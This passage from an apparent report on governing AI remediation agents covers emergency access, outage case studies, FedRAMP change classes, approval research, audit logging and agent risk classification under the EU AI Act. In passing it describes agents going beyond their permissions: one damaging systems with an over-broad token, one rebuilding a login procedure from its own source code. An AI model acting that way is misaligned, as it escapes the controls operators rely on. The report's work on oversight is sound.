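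An agent should not hold a break-glass account. Companies keep these accounts for times when their automation has failed, and the agent may be part of what failed. The account would also give the agent broad permission all the time. The PocketOS agent did damage with a token meant for web addresses, and a permanent administrator's password in a readable file would be far more dangerous. Temporary emergency access suits an agent better and fits the EU's rules, which require firms to grant emergency access only as needed and to keep users identifiable.

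If an agent turns off a fraud check and its credential expires after an hour, the agent loses access but the check stays off. The change therefore needs its own expiry date.

Access requests can also show whether too many changes are being classed as emergencies. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* lists tracking every request and detecting the misuse of emergency access for non-emergencies among the benefits of a formal process. If the shop's agent goes from five emergency requests a week to 50, either the shop has become less reliable or the agent is treating ordinary faults as emergencies.

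### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, caused an outage while protecting its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building web pages. Cloudflare (2025) describes two changes. The first raised the amount of each request that its firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. Engineers released this change gradually, then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they made a second change to switch the tool off.

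The second change went through a global configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds and cannot release them gradually. In an older version of Cloudflare's software, the change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. From 8:47 to 9:12 UTC, websites accounting for about 28 percent of the traffic Cloudflare serves returned errors.

The outage came from switching off a testing tool, not from the urgent fix itself. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so the emergency was no reason to switch it off everywhere at once. Cloudflare does not attribute the use of the global system to haste. Engineers followed the standard procedure and used a kill switch that relies on that system and is designed to disable faulty rules quickly. But nobody had ever applied the switch to that type of rule. An agent could easily make the same mistake by treating every change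 that helps with an emergency repair as equally urgent.

Prior review might not have prevented the outage, because a reviewer would have seen a familiar procedure and a tool that customers did not use. A gradual release would probably have limited it. If Cloudflare had sent the change to 1 percent of its servers and stopped after five minutes, the errors would have affected about 0.28 percent of traffic for five minutes instead of 28 percent for 25 minutes, or about one five-hundredth of the harm. This assumes that the affected websites were spread evenly and that the alarms could detect so small a problem.

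The global system also helped end the outage. Cloudflare declared an incident at 8:50 and reversed the change at 9:11, and the reversal reached the whole network within about a minute. A company therefore has reason to keep a fast channel for undoing changes, even if new changes must go through a slower one.

Cloudflare had suffered a similar but longer outage on 18 November, when an unrelated change spread across its whole network. It had started work on releasing configuration changes gradually but had not finished. Two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare published a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which it put ahead of all other work.

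### The NSA's outage of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, the US National Security Agency lost the use of NSANet, its internal network for classified communication. In a statement quoted in *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down* (Toropin and Tucker, 2026), the agency blamed "scheduled routine maintenance" and said that mission-critical capabilities remained operational. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after patching that followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language behind many websites.

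Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency closed its campus to most employees that evening and was still staggering their arrivals the next day. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* that the network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

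AI's part in this is indirect. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws that led to urgent calls for updates. A source told Matishak that Clayton's explanation was correct, but it was unknown whether AI had found the flaw the NSA was patching. None of these reports attributes the patching to an AI agent. Other organisations have had similar trouble. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that some patches for flaws found by AI were causing systems to fail.

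Calling a patch "routine maintenance" suggests a standard or normal change, while calling it a response to an urgent alert suggests an emergency change. Both descriptions may be accurate, because an agency can install an urgent patch during planned maintenance. How thoroughly the patch was tested matters more than its label, and neither description includes that information.

The case for skipping review is weaker for a security patch than for an outage, because the system still works. Suppose the shop learns of a flaw that gives attackers a 1 percent chance each day of doing $5 million of damage. Waiting then costs about $35 a minute on average, compared with $2,000 a minute for an evening outage. If 3 percent of patches bring the checkout down, at a cost of $120,000 each time, and testing catches half of these, testing saves an average of $1,800 per patch. A half-hour test is worth doing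 because the delay costs about $1,040, but a two-hour test is not, because the delay costs about $4,170.

These figures can change quickly once a patch is public. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use AI agents to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes. If the daily chance of an attack rises to 10 percent, even the half-hour test costs over $10,000, and the shop should patch at once. It could still start with a few servers and check that they restart properly.

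### What an emergency class needs

The shop could give its agent emergency powers under these conditions:

1. An engineer, or a monitoring rule that the agent cannot edit, declares the emergency.
2. Waiting for a person would cost more than approval of that particular change would save.
3. The change acts directly on the declared fault. Related tidying up, such as switching off a test tool, follows the normal procedure.
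4. Automatic checks still run, and new settings go to a few servers first.
5. Before acting, the agent records the purpose, the target, the expected result and the way back.
6. The agent's emergency access ends after an hour. The change itself comes up for a decision within a day.
7. A named engineer reviews the change by the end of the next working day, and the shop limits how many changes may await review.

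The second condition is the hardest to apply because nobody can accurately estimate the chance of a mistake during an outage. The shop would have to estimate it beforehand for each type of repair and accept that some estimates will be wrong.

People disagree about how quickly to fix security flaws. In November, US cyber authorities urged organisations to install a patch for a serious flaw in the programming language Java. A week later, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported warnings from former security officials and others that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Both may be right, since a company can immediately patch the systems that attackers can reach and test the patch for longer before installing it on the rest.

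The big cloud companies also differ on whether an incident should give an agent more freedom. AWS requires a person's approval no matter how severe the outage is, while Microsoft leaves the choice to its customers. Google's gateway can give an agent less freedom in a severe outage than in a minor one, because it requires approval when production is behaving abnormally.

Google's rule is almost the reverse of the emergency argument, and for good reason. A severe outage raises the cost of waiting, but it probably also raises the chance that the agent is wrong, because its record comes from ordinary incidents. A company can work out the cost of waiting from its sales figures, but it will have seen too few severe outages to know how often its agent makes mistakes in them.

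## Automated changes: whether an agent's repairs can be approved in advance

If the online shop has already approved such rollbacks as a standard change, the agent can perform one at 3 a.m. without waking the engineer or declaring an emergency. But a remediation agent chooses its repair during the incident, so the shop first has to decide what it is approving.

### Why some changes need no fresh approval

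A type of change should be approved in advance if it follows a fixed procedure, has known results and can do only limited damage when it fails. Restarting one of the shop's ten search servers meets all three conditions because the steps never vary, engineers have seen hundreds of restarts, and the other nine servers keep working if that one does not come back.

An agent that composes its own plan has no fixed procedure, even if it picks from ready-made steps. Six actions on five services give 30 possible steps and 27,000 possible three-step plans. Rehearsing all of them at ten minutes each would take about six months.

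If 98 of an agent's last 100 repairs worked, the team can expect about as many of the next 100 to work, provided the incidents are similar. But the repairs that fail could go wrong in almost any way, whereas a failed restart leaves one server down.

Limits on damage are the most reliable, because the infrastructure can enforce them even on plans nobody anticipated. For example, it can block any action that would take one search server out of service while another is down. The case for approving an agent's repairs in advance therefore depends mainly on such limits, and on whether they cover the combined effects of a plan's actions.

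### A procedure, a set of actions or an agent

The shop could approve one procedure: return the checkout's configuration to the last version that ran for a full day, on one server first and then on the rest. The agent would decide only when to start it. Or the shop could approve a set of actions with limits, so that the agent may roll back to any version from the past week, restart up to two checkout servers at a time and move up to 30 percent of one region's traffic to the other. Finally, it could approve the agent itself and accept any repair that the agent's role allows. The results depend on why customers cannot pay:

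| Fault | Approved procedure | Approved actions | Approved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new release has the wrong payment address | Rolls back, and payments resume | Rolls back, and payments resume | Rolls back, and payments resume |
| The same, but servers read the address only when they start | Rolls back, then needs an engineer | Rolls back and restarts the servers in pairs | Rolls back and restarts the servers as it sees fit |
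| The card company has changed its own address | Needs an engineer | Needs an engineer | Enters the new address, if it finds the right one |

The procedure is the easiest to review, but the agent can still start it at the wrong moment, such as when a harmless release happens to come before a failure at the card company.

The set of actions lets the agent repair more faults, but two actions that are each within their limits can together overload a region. Each of the shop's two regions can serve 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 at the evening peak. Moving 30 percent of one region's traffic to the other raises the second region's load to 910, which it can handle. Restarting two of a region's ten servers lowers its capacity to 800, which is enough for its usual load. If the agent does both, and the restarted servers are in the region receiving the extra traffic, that region gets 910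 requests a second but can serve only 800. The shop therefore needs a limit on the combined effect, such as a rule that capacity must always exceed traffic by at least a tenth.

Only an agent approved to choose its own repairs can respond when the card company changes its address. The same freedom would let it enter an address from a fraudster's email, so the shop has to rely on the agent's record. Many companies trust on-call engineers to make whatever repair seems right. But a new model can change an agent's behaviour in every service at once, whereas an engineer's judgment does not change overnight. The agent's record with one model is therefore weaker evidence of how it will behave with the next.

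For most repairs, an organization would do best to approve a set of actions in advance, under one limit that applies to all of them together. A reviewer can still work out the worst case, and the agent can combine steps that a fixed procedure would keep separate. Google's gateway, which offers its agents a curated list of tools, is close to this approach.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world with a kind of update it had released safely four times before. Its Falcon sensor is a program that watches computers for signs of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company updated the sensor in two ways. It tested new code automatically and manually, then released it to its own machines, then to early adopters and finally to all customers, who could choose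 to stay one or two versions behind. It checked "Rapid Response Content", which tells the existing code what behaviour to look for, with an automatic validator but did not release it in stages.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the new detection rules, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and the four earlier updates, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. One of the two rules released on 19 July contained a specific criterion in that field. The validator had passed the rule because it assumed the sensor would supply 21 values. When the sensor looked for the 21st value, it read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

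CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair every computer that had already crashed. Ten days after the release, about 99 percent of the Windows sensors were back online.

In both accounts CrowdStrike correctly stresses that this content is configuration data and not code. The distinction is a poor guide to the risk, because the data controlled code running in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a mistake in either could crash the machine. CrowdStrike classed the update by file type and so missed its effect. The shop would repeat the error if it approved all configuration edits in advance and reviewed only code, since the payment address is itself configuration.

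CrowdStrike says it released the update based on the March tests, the validator and the earlier successes. Those successes were weaker evidence than they seemed, because none of the four earlier updates used the faulty field. An agent's record can mislead in the same way. Fifty successful rollbacks of the shop's page layout are little evidence that the agent can safely roll back its payment settings.

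Some updates that protect against new attacks may fairly be considered too urgent for a staged release. The July update, however, gathered data on possible new techniques, so an hour's delay would probably have done little harm, and releasing it to a small group first would have exposed the crash. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases for this content and given customers more control over when they receive it.

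### AWS's name servers in October 2025

On 19 October 2025, AWS's own automation deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that keep these addresses up to date. The DNS Planner writes plans that specify which load balancers should receive traffic. The DNS Enactor puts the plans into effect, and three independent copies of it run in different locations so that the failure of one does not stop the others. The copies interfered with each other in four steps:

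1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest one.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional entry and replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in force.

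The entry was then empty, and the system was in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours after the failure began. Other services were disrupted until 2:20 that afternoon.

Applying a plan and deleting an old one are both routine, and a reviewer looking at either alone would have had good reason to approve it. The failure came from the order of the steps and from the first Enactor's safety check, which was out of date by the time it mattered. A company that classes each step separately will miss this kind of effect.

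Remediation agents may be especially prone to acting on outdated checks, because investigation takes time. Suppose the shop's agent finds at 3:00 that version 43 is faulty and is ready to roll it back at 3:14. If an engineer has released a corrected version 44 at 3:10, the rollback removes the correction. The agent should attach a condition to its command so that the release system performs the rollback only if version 43 is still live. A rollback that an engineer approved at 3:05 needs the same condition, because that approval also came before version 44.

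A second automated system made the problem worse later that morning. AWS had put new servers into service before their network settings reached them, so the servers alternately failed and passed health checks. The load balancers then removed capacity, some of it healthy. Engineers turned off this automatic response at 9:36 a.m., and AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Such a limit works even if the health checks are wrong.

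Approved procedures would not have been enough to end the outage. The system that manages AWS's physical servers became too overloaded to recover, and AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several repairs before restricting incoming work and restarting selected machines. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. A company that approves automated changes in advance needs to be able to withdraw that approval quickly and have people who can do the work in the meantime.

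### FedRAMP's classes of change

The US government has its own classes for changes to the cloud services it uses. FedRAMP, which certifies these services, long required providers to ask before making larger changes. Its *Significant Changes* describes how a provider submitted a request and engaged an assessor. In February 2026, its *Delivering Significant Change* announced that all providers could choose to send notices instead.

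The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), date from 24 June 2026. FedRAMP last amended them on 13 October, when it only updated references to NIST's controls. Providers may already use them, and from January 2027 they become compulsory for services that hold a certification, with grace periods. A provider first decides whether a change is significant. A FedRAMP draft from 2025 used NIST's definition, a change "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". The provider then assigns a class:

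| Class | Main tests | Notice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Part of normal duties, no major effect on availability, no need for executive approval | None |
| Adaptive | Some careful planning, few changes to security plans, checks afterwards | Within 10 business days of finishing |
| Transformative | A different risk profile, or major new design and testing | 30 and 10 business days before starting, then within 5 of finishing and 5 of verification |

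A change to the service's certification class falls outside these rules and needs a new assessment. The provider need not give notice of routine changes but must keep records of how it classified them. FedRAMP notes that routine changes include responses to incidents, are often fully automated and "may occur without human intervention". The classification does not depend on whether a person, a script or an agent makes the change.

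Suppose the shop's checkout were part of a cloud service for federal agencies. The class of a rollback could then depend on which version it restores. FedRAMP does not list rollbacks among its examples, but returning to yesterday's configuration after a bad release fits the routine class. A rollback that reopens a security hole is harder to classify, because it might pass the tests for a routine change but affects security more than most routine work does. The provider would be wiser to call it adaptive, because the notice for an adaptive change must list any new vulnerabilities.

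Reconfiguration covers an even wider range. Correcting a typing error in the payment address is routine. Editing the same line to switch to a different card processor may be transformative, because FedRAMP's examples of transformative changes include replacing a critical outside service that handles much of the information. A task that is routine for a provider's staff can also be too risky for an agent. FedRAMP lists updating firewall rules as routine, but AWS's agent was not allowed to add an inbound firewall rule when Takayama tried it in August.

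A patch that the agent writes during the incident is routine if it is a normal fix and goes through the regular development cycle. It is adaptive if it breaks something that other software relies on, or if it is much larger than usual. FedRAMP's example of a larger change is one taking "multiple weeks of development efforts". An agent may write as much code in an hour as people would in those weeks, so a provider should judge the patch's size by how much of the service it alters.

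To count as routine under FedRAMP, a change must also happen regularly. This requirement makes sense for people, who usually get better at work they do often, but an agent that writes a patch every night will soon meet it whether or not its patches are good. FedRAMP partly guards against this by describing routine changes as ones that rely on mature processes for finding and reducing risks. A provider should check that an agent's changes fit this description, not only that they happen often.

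These classes mainly determine whom the provider must notify and when. The provider decides which of its own staff approve a change, though each notice must include an approver's name and title. In an emergency, the provider may act first and send the notices later. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making a change.

### Whether formal approval prevents failures

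How much safety an organisation gives up by approving repairs in advance depends on how much safer formal approval makes changes. The best-known evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research programme that surveys people who build and run software. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software if an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, had to approve significant changes. The survey found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

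DORA also tested a possible explanation. Teams whose changes needed more approvals released less often and in larger batches, which was associated with more failures. A batch of 40 changes has more that can go wrong than a batch of two, and it is harder to find which change caused a failure.

An earlier book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, based on surveys from 2014 to 2017, went further. It called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", in a passage quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Their data support this for speed, since external approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery, but they found no correlation with failures.

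Surveys like these cannot show that approval boards cause poor performance. Companies with frequent outages may add boards in response, and DORA observes that organisations often react to problems by adding approvals. A board might therefore prevent some failures at a company that still has more of them than its competitors. The surveys also rely on respondents' estimates of their own failure rates. The results are a good reason not to expect much from an approval board, but they do not justify abolishing every kind of review.

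They also provide little evidence about the shop's engineer, who knows the checkout and reads one proposed rollback at a time. This review is closer to the peer review DORA recommends than to a weekly board meeting. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends combining peer review with automatic tests, giving risky changes more attention than safe ones, and making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. The 2019 report adds automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020), a separate survey, likewise associated effective change management with more automation and less manual approval.

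### What changed when AI began writing the code

All that research predates the spread of AI coding tools. In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5 percent fall in throughput and an estimated 7.2 percent rise in instability, which covers failed changes and the unplanned work of fixing them. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput but, as in 2024, also more instability. Harvey of DORA told TechTarget (2025) that it was no surprise to see throughput improve first.

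DORA checked whether faster delivery offset the instability, perhaps by letting teams fix faults sooner. It found no evidence of this, and instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. Google Cloud concludes that a larger volume of changes leads to instability unless a company has strong controls, such as automated tests and fast feedback. However, the survey is weak evidence about agents, because 61 percent of respondents said they never used AI in a largely unsupervised mode.

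More recent figures come from companies that sell tools for software teams. Faros, which collects data from 22,000 developers, reported in 2026 that production incidents per merged code change had risen by 242.7 percent. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presents August data from CircleCI, whose software builds and tests code. In that data, however, the main version of the code was passing its tests more often after a five-year low, and developers were repairing it sooner when it broke. Both findings may be right, because a change can pass every test and still fail in production.

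Some companies are adjusting their controls. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the increase in code changes by reviewing its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity, among other things.

None of these later sources tests whether formal approval reduces failures when AI writes the changes. AI might make a second reader more useful, because the author may not fully understand the code, but it also makes one harder to provide. That difficulty strengthens the case for approving safe types of change in advance and saving engineers' attention for the rest.

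The shop can also collect its own evidence. It could pick a low-risk repair, such as restarting a search server, and require approval for a randomly chosen half of the cases. After a few hundred restarts, it could compare failures and delays between the two groups. The experiment should not be run on deletions. Google has used this kind of experiment to evaluate its incident hypotheses, but a company with fewer incidents would need more time.

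### Keeping the agent's changes apart from people's

Approval in advance depends on good records, because nobody looks at each change beforehand. Segregation of duties, the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change, also depends on them. According to DORA, a company that meets this rule through code review should record who wrote each change and log every approval in a way that proves who gave it.

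An agent that works under an engineer's name undermines both records. If the agent writes a patch with the engineer's credentials and the engineer approves it, the log shows one person approving their own work, although the engineer was reviewing the agent's patch. If a colleague approves it instead, the log shows two people, although only one person examined the change. An auditor cannot tell either case from ordinary human work.

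Mixed records also hide how well the agent performs. Suppose 1 percent of the engineers' changes fail and 5 percent of the agent's do. If each makes 100 changes a month and the shop records them all under the engineers' names, it sees six failures in 200, or 3 percent. It might then blame its engineers for getting worse and leave the agent's approval in place. With separate records, it would know after a few months that the agent fails more often, and on which types of repair.

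Each agent needs its own identity, which saves time during an incident. If an agent turns out to have misread its data since midnight, an engineer can list everything it changed and suspend it without locking out any colleagues. This would be difficult if forty agents shared one identity. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that Google also requires a complete record of each agent's actions that nobody can alter.

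The record of a pre-approved repair should include the model's version as well as the agent's identity, because the agent behind an identity changes. It should also include the incident, the rule that allowed the repair, and who approved that rule and when. If failures rise after a new model is introduced, the organization can then suspend the approvals that were based on the old model.

When Azure SRE Agent uses an administrator's credentials for a repair, a log that recorded only the credentials would show the administrator as the author. The company needs separate entries for the agent that made the repair and the person who lent it the rights.

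Such a log does not show when an engineer acted on an AI tool's advice. In Amazon's retail outage of March 2026, an engineer followed an AI tool's mistaken advice but was still the author of the change. A company that wants to count such cases has to ask its engineers where each repair came from, and some will forget to answer when they are making repairs in the middle of the night.

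## Classifying the agent itself in risk schemes and law

Even if a company classifies each of its agent's repairs correctly, it may still have to classify the agent itself. AI laws and most published risk schemes set requirements for whole systems, and a company usually has to classify a system before the system has repaired anything. The online shop must therefore decide how risky its agent is without knowing what the next incident will require.

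### Purpose, capability, permission and behaviour

The shop could go by the agent's declared purpose, meaning what its maker says it is for. It could look instead at what the agent's model is capable of, at the permission ceiling (the most the agent's role could ever allow), or at how the agent usually behaves. These four bases often give different answers. Suppose the shop has three agents, all running on the same powerful model:

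- The coding assistant normally edits code on an engineer's laptop. One evening the engineer asks it to end an outage and lets it use the engineer's own permissions.
- The diagnostic agent can only read, but it can ask an administrator to lend it more rights, as a Reader-level Azure SRE Agent does.
- The restart agent has made a thousand harmless restarts, and its role would also let it delete a whole region.

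| Basis | Coding assistant | Diagnostic agent | Restart agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Low risk | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| Model capability | High risk | High risk | High risk |
| Permission ceiling | High risk during the outage | Low risk, or high if borrowed rights count | High risk |
| Usual behaviour | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |

A regulator can read an agent's declared purpose before anyone installs the agent, and can hold the maker to that purpose. But an engineer may use the agent for something else, as Amazon's engineers did when they let a coding tool change a live system.

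Capability cannot distinguish the three agents, because they share a model. A stronger model should reduce risk by misdiagnosing fewer faults, but it also increases risk because it is better at finding routes that nobody meant to give it. Microsoft's agent, for example, reconstructed a login procedure from its own source code.

The permission ceiling shows the worst an agent could do, but it depends on which permissions are counted. A reasonable limit is to include the rights that the product has a built-in way of lending to the agent, and to record separately that a person must agree first. If only its own role counted, the diagnostic agent would look harmless despite the rights it can borrow. Including every right that could ever be granted would put all agents in the top class, since an administrator can always rewrite a role.

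The restart agent's good record, like that of CrowdStrike's earlier updates, is little evidence about situations it did not include, such as a rare fault in which an agent might consider deleting a region. The record is also too short to rule out a costly risk. If the agent chose deletion in one repair out of 500, it would still have about one chance in seven of completing a thousand repairs without a deletion. At $100 million per deletion, the average cost would be $200,000 a repair. The true rate is probably far lower, but the record cannot establish that.

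Classifying an agent by its ceiling, the most damaging action its permissions allow, treats careful and careless agents alike. But lowering the ceiling is easy, while building a better record would take months. If the operator removes the agent's right to delete regions, the agent belongs in a lower class and can still perform all its usual restarts.

### One agent in four published schemes

Published schemes combine these bases differently, so the same agent can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another. The shop's agent, for example, could come in two versions that both start work when an alarm fires, investigate, and plan a repair. The cautious version asks an engineer before every change. The independent version restarts servers and rolls back releases without asking, but it asks before moving traffic and hands over to a person when it is stuck.

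AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts agents by their agency, meaning what they are allowed to do, and their autonomy, meaning how independently they decide and act. An agent in scope 1 can only read. In scope 2 it can make changes, but a person approves each one. In scope 3 a person starts the task and the agent finishes it without further approval. An agent in scope 4 also starts its own tasks, for instance when something changes in its environment. Under AWS's test, an agent that can change anything without a person approving that specific action is in scope 3 or higher.

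By that test, the cautious version is in scope 2, although the matrix describes scope 2 systems as ones that a person starts. The independent version is in scope 4 because an alarm starts it. If an engineer started it with a typed request and then left it unattended, the same agent making the same repairs would be in scope 3, with no more supervision than before.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role that remains for the user:

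| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with help on demand |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| L4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck, supplies credentials, signs off consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Watches, and can press an emergency off-switch |

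Both versions of the shop's agent fit L4, because each plans its own work and contacts the engineer only for approval or help. The diagnostic agent is probably L4 too, since asking for a missing credential is typical of that level.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a third approach. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it asks organisations to weigh individual risk factors rather than sort agents into risk classes. Some factors affect how much harm an agent could do, such as whether it can write as well as read and whether its actions are easy to reverse. Others affect how likely the harm is, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. Access to external systems affects both, because data can leak out and hostile text can come in. The restart agent would score high on potential harm and fairly low on likelihood. These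 two ratings describe it better than any single class, but IMDA gives no rule for combining them, so two companies could assess the same agent and disagree about whether to use it.

IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement, based partly on work by Feng and colleagues. The cautious version of the agent fits the second degree, in which it needs approval at significant steps, such as before writing to a database. The independent version fits the third, in which it needs approval only at critical steps or after failures.

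The most elaborate of these schemes is in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026). A company scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the actions it may take, the systems it can reach, its blast radius and how reversible its actions are. A single score of 3 makes the agent high-risk, and so does autonomy level L5. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that averaging could not hide a serious danger. They also calculate an average to separate low from medium risk, but it never changes the result, because the average is 1 if every score is 1, and otherwise the highest score has already decided the tier.

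A "public-facing" blast radius scores 3, so any agent that can break the shop's checkout is high-risk, even if an engineer approves every change. The placements are therefore as follows:

| Scheme | Cautious version | Independent version |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Scope 2 of 4 | Scope 4 of 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | L4 of 5 | L4 of 5 |
| IMDA's degrees of involvement | Second of 4 | Third of 4 |
| ARC | High risk | High risk |

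The cautious version ranks second from the bottom in AWS's scheme and second from the top in Feng and colleagues' scheme. AWS bases the class on whether a person approves each change, while Feng and colleagues base it on who does the planning. ARC's classification depends mainly on the single worst feature. A company that buys an agent "at level 4" therefore needs to know which scheme the level comes from.

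If the shop added permission to delete a region, neither version would change class in the AWS, Feng or ARC scheme. Feng and colleagues deliberately leave out permission because they treat autonomy as a design choice separate from an agent's tools. ARC already puts both versions in its top tier. The AWS matrix considers permission, but it raises agency and autonomy together, from "none" for both in scope 1 to "full" for both in scope 4. AWS points out that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, yet none of the matrix's scopes fits such an agent. AWS's remediation agent is an example, since a person approves each change but the ready-made role has a very high permission ceiling. Within weeks of the matrix's release, Huang (2025) proposed extending it to several dimensions in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*.

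### Classifying tasks, and certifying agents

A company can avoid some of these problems by classifying the agent's tasks. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business automation company, did this before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not work on the remaining 10 percent, which include production deployments and security changes.

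The shop's rollback would count as a production deployment, so Dayos's rules would bar the agent from doing it. That is a cautious choice for an IT help desk, but it would rule out much of the work companies buy remediation agents to do. The boundaries also need care, because Dayos lets the agent handle "access requests" alone but bars it from "permission modifications", and granting access usually means changing somebody's permissions. In the automatic tier, the person who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal.

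Feng and colleagues propose a certificate for the agent as a whole. An outside body would certify the highest autonomy level at which the agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. This suits remediation agents well in principle, because a new tool can make a harmless agent dangerous. But renewing the certificate could be a lot of work. AWS expanded what its agent may do in August and again in November, and each expansion would probably have required a renewal.

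The proposed test has a weakness when applied to repair agents. Examiners would first run the agent without help and rate it L5 if it completed enough tasks. Otherwise they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeded. An agent that restarted the wrong servers without asking would fail the unaided round, so it could end up with a lower autonomy rating than an agent that restarted the right ones. Examiners should also record what a repair agent did without permission in the rounds it failed.

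### A cloud region under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The main question for a remediation agent is whether it is a high-risk system. If it is, its provider must keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and meet cybersecurity requirements, among other duties.

Point 2 of the Act's Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of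 things such as automation and service efficiency, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes safety components more narrowly. In the text reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's page *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, they directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and safety and their property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres are one example. The recital excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity.

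Suppose an agent keeps a cloud region running, and the region hosts the system that sends out ambulances. The argument that this agent is high-risk has four premises:

1. The cloud region is critical digital infrastructure.
2. The agent takes part in managing and operating it.
3. If the agent malfunctions, the region may fail, and patients waiting for an ambulance may come to harm.
4. A component whose failure endangers health and safety is a safety component.

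Whether the first premise holds depends on who runs the region. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines also require the organisation using the system to have the official status of a "critical entity". The same agent could therefore be high-risk at a large cloud company but not at an online shop. An outside supplier may not know which customers have this status, because customers do not have to disclose it and can simply require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents.

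The second premise is hard to deny, but the third depends on a chain of events in which the agent makes a bad repair, the repair brings down the region, and the ambulance service has no working backup. The Commission usually wants a more direct link to harm. In one example from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid is not high-risk because it lacks that direct link, although its errors could affect the supply.

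Other examples support the argument. An intelligent traffic control system is high-risk partly because its failure could hold up ambulances, which is also an indirect harm. A system that warns grid operators of a coming outage is not high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself and a false warning creates no outage. A remediation agent does act, and a wrong repair can create an outage, so that reasoning would not apply to it.

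The amended definition supports the fourth premise almost word for word. The objection is that recital 55 requires direct protection, and that reading the definition without this limit would classify nearly every AI system on which a hospital's computers depend as a safety component. A court could use the recital to narrow the definition or follow the articles' broader wording.

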